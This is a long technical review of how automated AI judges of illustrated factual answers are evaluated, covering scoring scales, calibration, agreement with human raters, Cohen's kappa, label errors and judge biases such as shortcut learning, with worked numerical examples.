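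*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that no single scoring range was best for every model and dataset. It tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, with small open models on tasks such as rating summaries and translations. Each range gave the highest rank correlation in at least one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the range on a separate set of labelled examples worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

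Both studies used judges that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The effect may be smaller for a judge like FactJudge, which learns its scale from thousands of scored examples. But its developers have to choose the scale before the experts start scoring, since changing it later could mean rescoring all 8,000 examples. A pilot with a few hundred examples on two scales would take much less work.

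### Combining answers to several questions

FactVerse's question score counts correct answers, so a picture that passes four questions out of five gets 80 whichever one it fails. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, tested a method called Soft-TIFA that changes both the counting and the averaging. Their prompts describe scenes such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The method asks one question about each element, takes the probability that the vision-language model assigns to the correct answer, and averages these probabilities. (TIFA is an older method that counts correct answers, as FactVerse does.)

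The average can be arithmetic or geometric. The geometric mean of N probabilities is the Nth root of their product, so one very low value reduces it more than it reduces the arithmetic mean. Suppose a picture of a rescue has a probability of 0.95 for each of four facts and 0.05 for the position of the hands. The arithmetic mean is 0.77 and the geometric mean is 0.53.

To test the methods, people marked an image as correct only if every element was right. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect image, and the figures below give the percentage of pairs in which the method scored the correct image higher.

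| Method | Correct image scored higher |
|---|---|
| TIFA | 91.6% |
| VQAScore | 92.4% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0% |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5% |

The geometric mean ranks images best, but its average overstates the share of images that are entirely correct. People judged 31.0% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to be entirely correct, while the generator's average score was 44.6. The average was too high for all eight generators in the study, probably in large part because the geometric mean takes the Nth root. If each of ten elements has a 0.9 chance of being right, the geometric mean is 0.9, but the chance that all ten are right is only 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 if the errors are independent.

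Neither mean is strict enough for first aid. The rescue picture's 0.53 would pass a cut-off of 0.5, even though the model is almost certain that the hands are in the wrong place. The product of the five probabilities is 0.04 and the lowest is 0.05, so the picture would fail if either were used as the score. But both fall quickly when a judge is unsure about one unimportant detail, so an evaluator might use them only for questions about safety.

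### Thresholds and calibration

A publisher eventually has to turn the score into a decision. A higher cut-off rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. If the score p really is the probability that an answer is correct, the best cut-off follows from the costs of the two errors:

pass if p > W / (W + R)

The cut-off is W/(W + R), where W is how bad it is to pass a wrong answer and R is how bad it is to reject a correct one. If passing a wrong first-aid picture is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the cut-off is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

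The formula fails if the scores are consistently too high or too low, and a correlation with human scores may not reveal this. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 lower than people do. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores, but Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, is only 0.45. Calibration corrects this bias by fitting the judge's scores to human labels.

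Suppose experts have checked 100 answers, 20 at each of five raw scores. The two right-hand columns show the results of two common calibration methods.

| Raw score | Actually correct | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 of 20 (0.20) | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 6 of 20 (0.30) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 0.74 | 0.80 |

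Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b)), by choosing the a and b that minimize the cross-entropy loss. Here a is about 6.24 and b is about −4.56. Because it fits only two numbers, it can work with a small set of labels, but it does badly if the true relationship has another shape.

Isotonic regression assumes only that an answer with a higher raw score is never less likely to be correct. The groups at 0.6 and 0.7 break this rule, so the method merges them and gives both the merged group's accuracy, which is 14 of 40, or 0.35. It can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling because it fits noise when labels are few. It can also create ties, as it does here, whereas Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order as long as a is positive.

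The raw scores in this example are too high by 0.24 on average. A cut-off of 0.5 on the raw score would pass all 100 answers, including the 54 wrong ones. The same cut-off on either calibrated score passes only the top two groups, which contain 28 of the 46 correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. This raises balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.69. The stricter cut-off of 0.9 on the raw score would pass the top group, in which one answer in five is wrong. No group reaches 0.9 on either calibrated score, so a person would have to check every answer.

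An evaluator should measure the improvement on answers not used for fitting, since any method looks better on the data it was fitted to. In *JudgeMoE*, for example, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to combine the score probabilities of six judges into one score that matches human ratings. Its calibration error on test data was 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.179 to 0.221 for single judges and simpler combinations. The tasks were general, such as dialogue and translation.

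FactJudge learned to reproduce experts' scores, so its image ratings may already be close to the right level. FactVerse's overall score has no such link to human labels. Shan and colleagues compare it with human judgment only through rank correlations, and the floor of 20 and the constant format points could have almost no effect on those. Isotonic regression on a few hundred answers that experts had marked as acceptable or not would show how often answers scoring 60 are good enough to publish.

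Two answers can both score 60 overall, one because it is vague throughout and the other because it has excellent text but a dangerous picture. Calibrating only the overall score gives both the same probability. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to calibrate the image score separately or set a minimum image score that the other scores cannot offset.

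## How closely judges agree with human raters

Shan and colleagues measured how closely FactVerse's scores agreed with experts' judgments. With every component in place, Kendall's tau was 0.78 and Spearman's rho was 0.85. They then replaced or removed components and measured the agreement again.

| What produced the scores | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework with FactJudge | 0.78 | 0.85 |
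| Framework with GPT-4o as the judge | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Framework with untuned Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o alone, scoring each answer as a whole | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Framework with no judge | 0.42 | not reported |

### How much of the agreement comes from FactJudge

The 0.78 is for the whole framework, which also includes questions about the images, recall of key terms, CLIP similarity and a format check. None of these figures measures how closely FactJudge's own ratings match the experts' ratings, so readers have to infer its contribution from the replacements.

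Comparing FactJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from, most directly shows the effect of fine-tuning, which raised tau by 0.14. FactJudge's tau is 0.08 higher than GPT-4o's in the same framework. GPT-4o's tau rose by 0.09 when it worked inside the framework instead of giving one overall verdict. So about half of FactVerse's lead over the single-verdict method comes from the framework and half from the judge.

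Removing FactJudge lowers tau from 0.78 to 0.42, mostly because the framework then has no judge at all. It loses the image score and half of two other scores, and nothing replaces them. Using the untuned model as the judge raises tau to 0.64, which accounts for 0.22 of the 0.36 drop. Fine-tuning accounts for the remaining 0.14.

FactJudge also had an advantage over GPT-4o because it was trained on thousands of expert scores. If the experts in the comparison came from the team that scored its training data, some of its lead could come from having been fitted to how strictly that team scores. Giving GPT-4o a few dozen scored examples would help test this.

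Some of the smaller differences are hard to reconcile. Removing the rule-based part of the framework lowered tau to 0.72. Removing only key-term recall, which Shan and colleagues count as one of the rule-based measures, lowered it further, to 0.69. This can happen if the other rule-based measures lower tau once recall is gone, but removing either of them alone also lowered tau. I would not give much weight to differences of 0.03.

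### What the correlations compare

The paper does not state how many items these correlations are based on. The obvious guess is two rankings of FactVerse's ten systems, but without ties these could not produce the reported tau values of 0.70 and 0.72. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so tau would equal (45 − 2k)/45, where k is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. Tau would be 0.78 with five such pairs, 0.73 with six, 0.69 with seven and 0.64 with eight.

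Another published figure gives a better idea of the length of the list. According to Shan and colleagues, removing FactJudge shifted ranks by an average of 4.2 positions. That is too much for ten systems:

1. A tau of 0.78 means that the full framework and the experts order about 5 pairs differently. A tau of 0.42 means about 13 pairs for the version without a judge.
2. The two versions of the framework can therefore differ from each other on at most 5 + 13 = 18 pairs.
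3. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of one pair and moves two systems by one place each. Eighteen swaps move the ten systems by at most 36 places in total, or 3.6 places each.

The same calculation for longer lists gives a minimum of 12 entries. The maximum is about 50, because in a longer list a drop in tau from 0.78 to 0.42 would have to move the average entry by more than 4.2 places. Forty entries would fit, and ten systems on four tasks would give 40 averages.

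This reconstruction assumes there were no ties and both figures describe the same list. If it is right, the experts and the framework agreed about average scores, and the 0.78 is little evidence of how well they agreed on single answers. The figure would also be fairly uncertain, because with forty entries a tau of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.85, which includes the 0.70 for GPT-4o. The gap between the two judges is probably less uncertain than this interval suggests, since both scored the same entries.

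### Agreement on averages and on single answers

A judge can match the experts' average score for every system and still be unreliable on individual answers. As an invented example, suppose three systems each answer four questions, and both the experts and a judge score each answer out of 10.

| System | Experts' scores | Judge's scores | Average (same for both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 2, 8, 4 | 5 |
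| B | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 7, 3, 9, 5 | 6 |
| C | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 8, 4, 10, 6 | 7 |

The judge ranks the systems exactly as the experts do, so tau for the systems is 1. Within each system, it orders three of the six pairs of answers correctly and reverses the other three, so tau for the answers is 0. If the pass mark is 6, the judge agrees with the experts on whether an answer passes in 6 of the 12 cases, the number expected from tossing a coin.

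The judge is off by three points on a typical answer, but its errors cancel out in the averages. They cancel more reliably in real benchmarks, which have many more questions. If errors of this size were independent, the average over the 750 questions in one FactVerse task would be off by about 0.1 points. Adding questions doesn't cancel errors that consistently favour one generator.

A judge's average scores, if accurate, are mostly enough for choosing between generators, but not for deciding whether to publish one picture of a choking rescue, because the judge could still be wrong about that picture.

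The published comparison of Q-Judger with human raters uses average ratings. Li and colleagues had senior experts rate images from 1 to 10 on five dimensions, ranked 18 generators by their average ratings, and compared this ranking with Q-Judger's. The overall rank correlation (rho) was 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. Real-world fidelity, the dimension closest to factual correctness, had the same two values, and no dimension fell below 0.86.

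With 18 generators, a rho of 0.92 means that Q-Judger typically ranks a generator about two places away from where the experts rank it. The 95% interval for rho is roughly 0.79 to 0.97, and agreement may be lower for newer generators. Even with a rho this high, Q-Judger could miss many wrong details in single images.

### A test on single images

In *GenExam*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agreement image by image. Their benchmark consists of drawing tasks in the style of school and college exams, in subjects such as chemistry, geography and music. Each task has a reference image and between 3 and 14 weighted yes-or-no scoring points, such as "Does the molecule contain exactly 8 carbon atoms?" The weights add up to 1.

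The judge is GPT-5, prompted but not fine-tuned. It sees the reference image, answers the scoring points, and rates spelling, logical consistency and readability from 0 to 2. The scoring points make up 70% of the overall score, and each rating makes up 10%.

Five experts gave 250 generated images an overall rating from 1 to 10. All the images came from one generator, GPT-Image-1, so the judge could not raise its correlation with the experts' ratings just by telling good generators from bad ones.

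| Automatic score | Tau with experts | Rho with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, GPT-5 as judge | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Overall score, Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Scoring points only, GPT-5 as judge | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| VQAScore | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Wang and colleagues chose the 70/10/10/10 weights to fit human preferences. If they used these same 250 images, the first figure slightly overstates the agreement, but the scoring points alone match human ratings nearly as well. The choice of judge matters less here than the method, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash perform almost equally well, while the two measures of general fit between image and prompt are nearly useless.

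A tau of 0.67 on single images may well be a better result than FactVerse's 0.78 if FactVerse compares averages. The tests also differ in that a drawing exam has precise requirements, which the judge can check one at a time with separate questions, and a correct drawing for the judge to compare with.

The experts also went through the scoring points. The judge's total for these points, on a 0-to-1 scale, differed from the experts' average by 0.10. A typical task has about seven points, worth around 0.14 each, so the totals usually differed by less than one point. But opposite mistakes on the same image cancel out in this figure, and a single missed point can be the important one. GenExam therefore also reports a strict score, which counts an image as correct only if it passes every scoring point and gets full marks on the other three ratings.

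### FactJudge on fifty single items

Shan and colleagues also tested FactJudge on single items from outside FactVerse. They took correct pairs of images and text from ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and altered them to create wrong ones. The test set has 50 items. The counts and 95% confidence intervals below were calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
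|---|---|---|---|
| FactJudge | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 83% |
| GPT-4o | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52% to 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 29 of 50 | 58% | 44% to 71% |

FactJudge got three more items right than GPT-4o, a lead that can't be statistically significant whichever items each model got right. Both models judged the same items, so the comparison depends on the items that only one of them got right. In the best case for FactJudge, there were three such items and it got all three. Even then, two equally good judges would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time, in one direction or the other.

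The seven-item lead over the untuned model is better evidence that fine-tuning helped, but it is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the untuned model was right on at most one item that FactJudge got wrong.

Interpreting these scores also depends on how many of the 50 items are altered, which the paper does not specify. If all of them are, a judge that rejects everything would score 100%. Some of FactJudge's lead could then come from strictness, which its training may have encouraged. If half are altered, the untuned model's 58% is barely better than guessing.

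Shan and colleagues take the result as evidence that FactJudge did not overfit to its training data. An outside test is the right way to check for overfitting, but fifty items are too few to be conclusive. If 72% is close to the true figure, FactJudge gets more than one item in four wrong on this kind of material, which a reader would not expect from the correlation of 0.78.

### Cohen's kappa

Percentages like these can be misleading when most answers are correct, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

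κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose people mark 90 of 100 answers as correct. A judge also marks 90 as correct, but only 84 of them are the same answers. They both reject the same 4, so they agree on 88. By chance they would agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which is poor.

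The GPT-4o judge of Korean fire-safety answers also agreed with people on 88% of answers. However, people had marked 28% of these answers as incorrect, and the judge flagged nearly all of them. Its kappa is 0.74.

Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on a scale from 0 to 10, scores of 8 and 9 count as much against agreement as scores of 1 and 9. Weighted versions give partial credit for close scores. Kappa also depends on the share of correct answers in the dataset, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare.

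Han and colleagues used kappa to measure how closely 54 general models agreed with human raters. Three experts and the models each scored the same 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers. Kappa between pairs of experts averaged 0.80.

Han and colleagues first dropped every model whose scores correlated below 0.80 with the experts' average, which left 36. They then measured how many standard deviations each model's kappa with the experts was from the experts' kappa with one another. Twenty-three models were within one standard deviation, and four were more than one above. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa, 0.813. They leave open whether judges like this are more reliable than a single expert or just ignore subtleties on which experts reasonably differ.

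The cut-off depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three values, one for each pair of the three experts. The published results imply that this standard deviation is only about 0.02 to 0.03. A very small difference in kappa can decide whether a model passes, as when Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753 and Qwen3-4B failed with 0.749.

None of the 54 models behaved like the hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 too low but still correlates highly with people. Every model with a correlation of at least 0.80 had a kappa of at least 0.70. With only three possible scores and a clear definition of each, a judge has little room to be consistently harsh. FactJudge's image scale has eleven steps, and its definitions vary between tasks, so a constant gap of a point or two seems more likely there. Kappa would reveal such a gap, as would the average difference between the judge's scores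 and people's.

### How far people agree with one another

Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score what people had produced with chatbots on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to an employer, and inventing funny acronyms. Three human raters scored 54 submissions for each task to check GPT-5's scoring.

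The table gives rank correlations. The last column is a calculation from the first, explained below.

| Task | Two human raters | Judge and the raters' average | Expected for a fourth human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreate an image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Write to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Invent funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Averaged over the tasks, the published figures for judge-human and human-human agreement are both 0.30. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But they compared the judge with the average of three people, and each person with only one other. This favors the judge, because averaging cancels out some individual quirks and so makes the average easier to agree with.

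If the correlation between any two raters is r, a further rater of the same kind should have this correlation with the average of k others:

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With three raters and r = 0.28, this gives 0.39. By this standard, the judge did slightly better than another human on the images and about half as well on the two writing tasks. But the samples are small, and the judge's 0.17 has a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.43, so the judge could be as good as a human on that task.

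Morabito and colleagues also describe agreement among people as the practical ceiling for a judge. That is too low a ceiling when the judge is compared with an average. A judge that perfectly tracked whatever the raters have in common would reach a correlation of

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

with their average, which is 0.81 for the images, 0.73 for the messages and 0.68 for the acronyms. Adding raters raises this limit. With ten raters instead of three, the limit for the acronyms would be 0.86.

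People agree with each other much more when the question is factual. FactVerse's annotators reached multi-rater kappas of 0.72 to 0.84 on the 20% of samples that Shan and colleagues selected for this check. The experts in the study by Han and colleagues, who had reference answers, reached 0.80. Low agreement about how funny an acronym is, then, is weak evidence about how reliably a model can judge hand positions.

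FactVerse's figures probably overstate how much experts would agree on ordinary requests, since the team discarded ambiguous items. For example, two experts could reasonably score a picture of chest thrusts differently if the request doesn't specify whether the patient is pregnant.

### Checking a judge against other models

Because human ratings are expensive, some researchers compare their judge with stronger models instead. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to judge whether images meet lists of requirements. This judge agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 90% of statements, while GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 93%.

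This is good evidence that the cheaper judge can stand in for the expensive ones, but weaker evidence that it is right. If GPT-6 Sol is right about 95% of the statements, a judge that agrees with it on 90% could be right about anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the disagreements fall on GPT-6 Sol's mistakes. If all three models share a mistake, such as accepting a plausible but wrong hand position, comparing them won't reveal it.

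The 90% agreement also needs a correction for chance. It corresponds to a kappa of 0.80 if both models pass half of the statements, but only 0.44 if both pass nine in ten.

### Rating forms and wrong labels

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on how the people were asked to rate. An expert who gives an attractive image one overall rating may not mark it down for a small error, but has to record the error when answering a list of specific questions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the experts gave the overall rating before they went through the scoring points, so the list could not influence it. This makes the agreement between the judge's detailed score and the experts' overall rating more convincing.

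Li and colleagues also used two rating forms. The training labels were scores on specific criteria, while the experts in the final comparison gave general ratings. A judge that had only learned how people fill in the first form would have trouble matching the experts' general ratings.

Wiles and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of rating template for Gecko, a benchmark for image generators. They collected more than 100,000 ratings with four templates: a rating scale, marks on individual words of the prompt, yes-or-no questions, and a choice between two images. Using several templates on the same images helps show whether raters disagree because the prompt is ambiguous or because one image is hard to judge, which a single template can't show.

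Finally, some human labels are wrong. A 2023 audit found errors in at least 6% of the labels in one subset of a fact-checking benchmark. Errors can be much more common when labels record only whether an answer matches a list of reference answers, as in the dataset that Feng and colleagues checked.

Even a 6% error rate can have a large effect when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims are really unsupported, similar to the share in RAGTruth, and 6% of all labels are wrong at random. About 5 of the 80 unsupported claims are then labeled "supported", and about 55 of the 920 supported claims are labeled "unsupported". The dataset then has about 130 claims labeled "unsupported", but only about 75 of them really are unsupported.

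A perfect judge would reject those 75 and pass the other 55. It would seem to catch just 58% of the unsupported claims, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.79.

The best checkers on LLM-AggreFact score about the same, at 79.5 out of 100, but the missing points can't all be attributed to wrong labels. The benchmark averages eleven datasets, and in most of them unsupported claims are much more common than in RAGTruth, so wrong labels have less effect. Annotators' mistakes also cluster on difficult claims rather than occurring at random. Still, the example shows why any judge may be unable to gain a few more points on such a benchmark, and why a judge that does gain them may have learned the annotators' mistakes.

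## Which errors judges miss and which they invent

A judge that never sees the source will make mistakes for that reason alone. But even judges with all the information they need misread pictures, favour one verdict over the other, and respond to clues that have nothing to do with the facts.

### Misreading the picture

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted a judge's mistakes by cause. The benchmark breaks each image prompt into separate requirements, such as an object's colour or who is touching what. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted but not fine-tuned, decided whether each image met each requirement. Five people independently labelled 1,200 of these cases, and Gemini disagreed with the majority on 168.

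| Main cause of the disagreement | Gemini wrongly passed | Gemini wrongly failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or a logical combination | 20 | 28 | 28.6% |
| Position, relationship or action | 19 | 22 | 24.4% |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 | 21.4% |
| Text in the image | 8 | 14 | 13.1% |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 10 | 11 | 12.5% |

The requirements come from the prompt, so this tests whether a picture follows the prompt, not whether it is factually correct. But the judge has to read the picture in both cases, and the top two causes, which make up 53% of the total, are also relevant to checking facts. To check a rescue picture, a judge has to find the rescuer's hands and the patient's ribs and belly button, then work out how they line up.

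Gemini, GPT-5.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an untuned open model, are all lenient judges for someone trying to keep errors out. According to the published scores, people failed 208 cases, of which Gemini passed 35%, GPT-5.6 passed 33% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed 62%. Gemini rejected 10% of the 992 cases that people passed. Because there were so many more of these, it still wrongly failed more cases than it wrongly passed, which is why Wang, Li and colleagues call it moderately conservative.

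Wang, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on about 300,000 samples of Gemini's verdicts and explanations. It agreed with people on 83% of the cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Both figures can be correct only if the model wrongly passed at most about 15 of the 208 bad cases and wrongly failed roughly a fifth of the good ones. If so, it mostly invents errors, whereas Gemini often misses them. This would be strange for a model trained to copy Gemini, and one of the published figures may be wrong.

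Some of the 168 disagreements are cases that people also find hard. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 80% on logical reasoning to 90% on style, and it was highest on the kinds of requirement the five people agreed on most. But difficulty doesn't explain all of them, because a single person matched the majority of the other four 95% of the time.

Fine-tuning improves some visual skills much more than others. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) tested two of these skills with generated images. In one task, the model judged whether two household objects were arranged in the stated direction. In the other, it judged whether a computer-rendered human body was anatomically possible.

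| | Direction | Anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 99% | 78.2% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 91.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 75.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 71.0% | 52.0% |

The prompted models were close to guessing on anatomy. They tended to invent errors in active poses, calling a pose such as kicking a football impossible. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the contrast suggests that a judge could more easily learn where a rescuer's hands belong than whether an arm bends correctly.

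### Text inside images

Judges must read text in an image more exactly than most of the picture, since one wrong digit can make a chart false. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted Gemini 3 Flash judge with people on 500 images and found a rank correlation (rho) of 0.87. Agreement was closest for pictures of objects and weaker for prompts that depend on exact characters and fine layout, such as a timeline of Chinese dynasties. The paper gives no separate number for those prompts.

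In *UniGenBench++*, by contrast, Gemini was right on 87.5% of the requirements about text, slightly above its overall 86%. Both results may be right if the text in *UniGenBench++* is mostly short, because a single sign is easier to read than an infographic full of names and dates.

FactJudge may be especially unreliable at judging lettering in images if the images are shrunk and its prompt already contains the expected wording. An evaluator could have the model transcribe enlarged sections of the image before giving it the reference, then use a program to compare the transcription with the reference.

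### Leaning towards one verdict

Some judges give nearly everything the same verdict. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of images, each with a true original and a copy with one edited fact, such as a film poster that credits an actor who was not in the film. The model sees one image at a time and has to decide whether it is real or fake. It gets no question or reference answer, so it also has to work out which detail to check.

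Two models built to detect fake images failed on all 1,000 test pairs. FakeVLM labelled every image real, and UniGenDet labelled every image fake. General models given only a prompt also favoured one label. The last column below, calculated from the published figures in the other three, gives the share of pairs in which the model swapped the two labels.

| Model | Altered images caught | True images passed | Both right | Labels swapped |
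|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.5% | 86.3% | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with search | 24.7% | 76.7% | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.9% | 37.3% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B with search | 53.0% | 42.5% | 10.1% | 14.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 89.2% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 with search | 27.4% | 98.5% | 26.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.8% | 95.0% | 32.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that FactJudge was fine-tuned from, gave both images the same label in 89% of pairs. InternVL gave them different labels more often, but when it did, it was right about as often as it was wrong, so it had essentially no ability to tell true images from altered ones.

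Chen and colleagues mainly measure the share of pairs with both labels right, because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. But tossing a coin for each image would score 25%, more than most of these models achieve, so a model can improve its score just by varying its answers.

This seems to be what happened when two of the models received search results. The share of pairs in which InternVL got both labels right rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the share in which it swapped them rose by 6.0 points. Its balanced accuracy fell from 50.1% to 47.7%, and Qwen's fell from 52.4% to 50.7%. Only Kimi clearly benefited, with its balanced accuracy rising from 53.1% to 62.9%. Search helps only if the model picks the right detail to look up and compares the result with what the image shows.

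Chen and colleagues' remedy is an agent that keeps a table of facts to check. For each fact, it records what the image shows, what the evidence supports, and whether the question is settled. Using Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent caught 48.8% of altered images and passed 61.8% of true ones. Its lean toward one verdict was much smaller, but balanced accuracy was still only 55.3%.

FactJudge has an easier task because it receives the question and a reference answer. Its base model passes almost everything, and this tendency could still cause FactJudge to miss errors. Training data in which 80% of the answers contain errors could have the opposite effect, causing it to flag errors in correct answers. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal either problem.

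### Shortcuts behind near-perfect scores

A fine-tuned judge can also do well on a test without learning the task. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied judges that had to find the one wrong step in a log of an AI agent playing a text game. In one log, for example, the agent wrongly decides that a CD can substitute for a cellphone. The task resembles fact-checking because the judge has to compare one statement with the rest of the text.

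Each error in the benchmark came from an instruction inserted into the agent's prompt at one step. The insertion also stopped the agent from writing any reasoning after that step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs, without using the content of the text.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned each of two Qwen models twice with low-rank adaptation, the method used for FactJudge. They tested the models on logs from tasks outside the training data. Then they filled the empty steps after each error with plausible reasoning about the task. The error stayed where it was, so the right answer did not change.

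| Judge | Original logs | With reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 100.0% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Same 8-billion model before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the prompted ones lost at most 9. To check whether the extra text alone caused the drop, Xu and Gao added one generic sentence to every step before the error, and the fine-tuned judges lost no points. Adding the same sentence to every step after the error lowered their scores by between 1 and 59 points.

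The larger fine-tuned judge still did better on the changed logs than it had before fine-tuning, so it had learned something besides where the reasoning stops. That may have been a second shortcut, because a simple word-based classifier that reads each step on its own found the error in all 311 logs.

Researchers hold back test items to check that a judge hasn't memorized its training data. This doesn't rule out that the judge relies on a clue that runs through the whole dataset, because the same process produced the training and test items. A near-perfect score on the held-out items is therefore good evidence that the judge will do well on more data from that process, but weak evidence that it checks what its makers wanted it to check.

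The risk is greatest when researchers insert the errors, as Shan and colleagues did for some of FactJudge's training data. In a second benchmark, Xu and Gao compared inserted errors with ones that agents had made. A trained classifier that was given only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the classifier's gap may come from subject matter, since all the coding errors were inserted.

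Xu and Gao propose four tests, which could be adapted to a judge of illustrated answers:

1. Give a simple model only part of the input and see whether it can predict the label. If a classifier can predict experts' scores from the texture of an image, the dataset contains a shortcut.
2. Change the suspected clue but not the error, for instance by redrawing a correct picture in another generator's style.
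3. Score the judge only on items where the clue gives the wrong answer.
4. Recalculate the results with a different mix of errors or a different measure, and see whether the ranking of judges changes.

The second test has to measure accuracy as well as whether the judge's answer follows the clue. When Xu and Gao moved the point where the reasoning stopped, at most 8.4% of any fine-tuned judge's answers moved with it. Judges that lost a correct answer usually chose some other wrong step, so only the fall in accuracy showed that they depended on the clue.

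### Length, tone and citations

Writing style can mislead a judge in a similar way. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early research found prompted judges favour longer answers. Xu and Gao cite work by Advani (2026) in which judges accepted agents' failed runs that ended in confident language. Fine-tuned judges can acquire such habits during training, as ThinknCheck did with phrases copied from the document.

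A judge's preference for long answers is particularly unhelpful on factual tasks. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims 36% of the time. A judge should therefore fail long answers more often, and one that rewards length will miss many of their errors.

To measure how style affects a judge, an evaluator has to change the style and keep the facts the same. For example, an evaluator could write three variants of a first-aid answer that puts the rescuer's hands in the wrong place. The first adds true but unnecessary sentences, the second removes every "usually" and "may", and the third cites a first-aid manual that does not support the instruction. If the judge passes any variant more often than the original, the increase is the effect of that change in style.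 The citation variant is a fair test only if the judge can see the manual or has a reference answer.

A fine-tuned judge needs to be tested separately from its base model, because its biases depend on its training examples. If the answers that experts scored 10 were also the longest, the judge may have learned to reward length even if its base model did not.

### Favouring the judge's own model family

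A judge may also favor its own text or text from related models. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. Suppose a judge passes 80% of its own family's answers and 70% of other models' answers. If experts find that 78% and 71% are correct, the judge's pass rate is 2 points too high for its own family and 1 point too low for the others, so the bias is 3 points rather than the full 10-point gap in pass rates.

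*Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusted for quality, but used a statistical model to do so. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality justified. Older, weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The study found no bias towards related models in the Llama and Mistral families.

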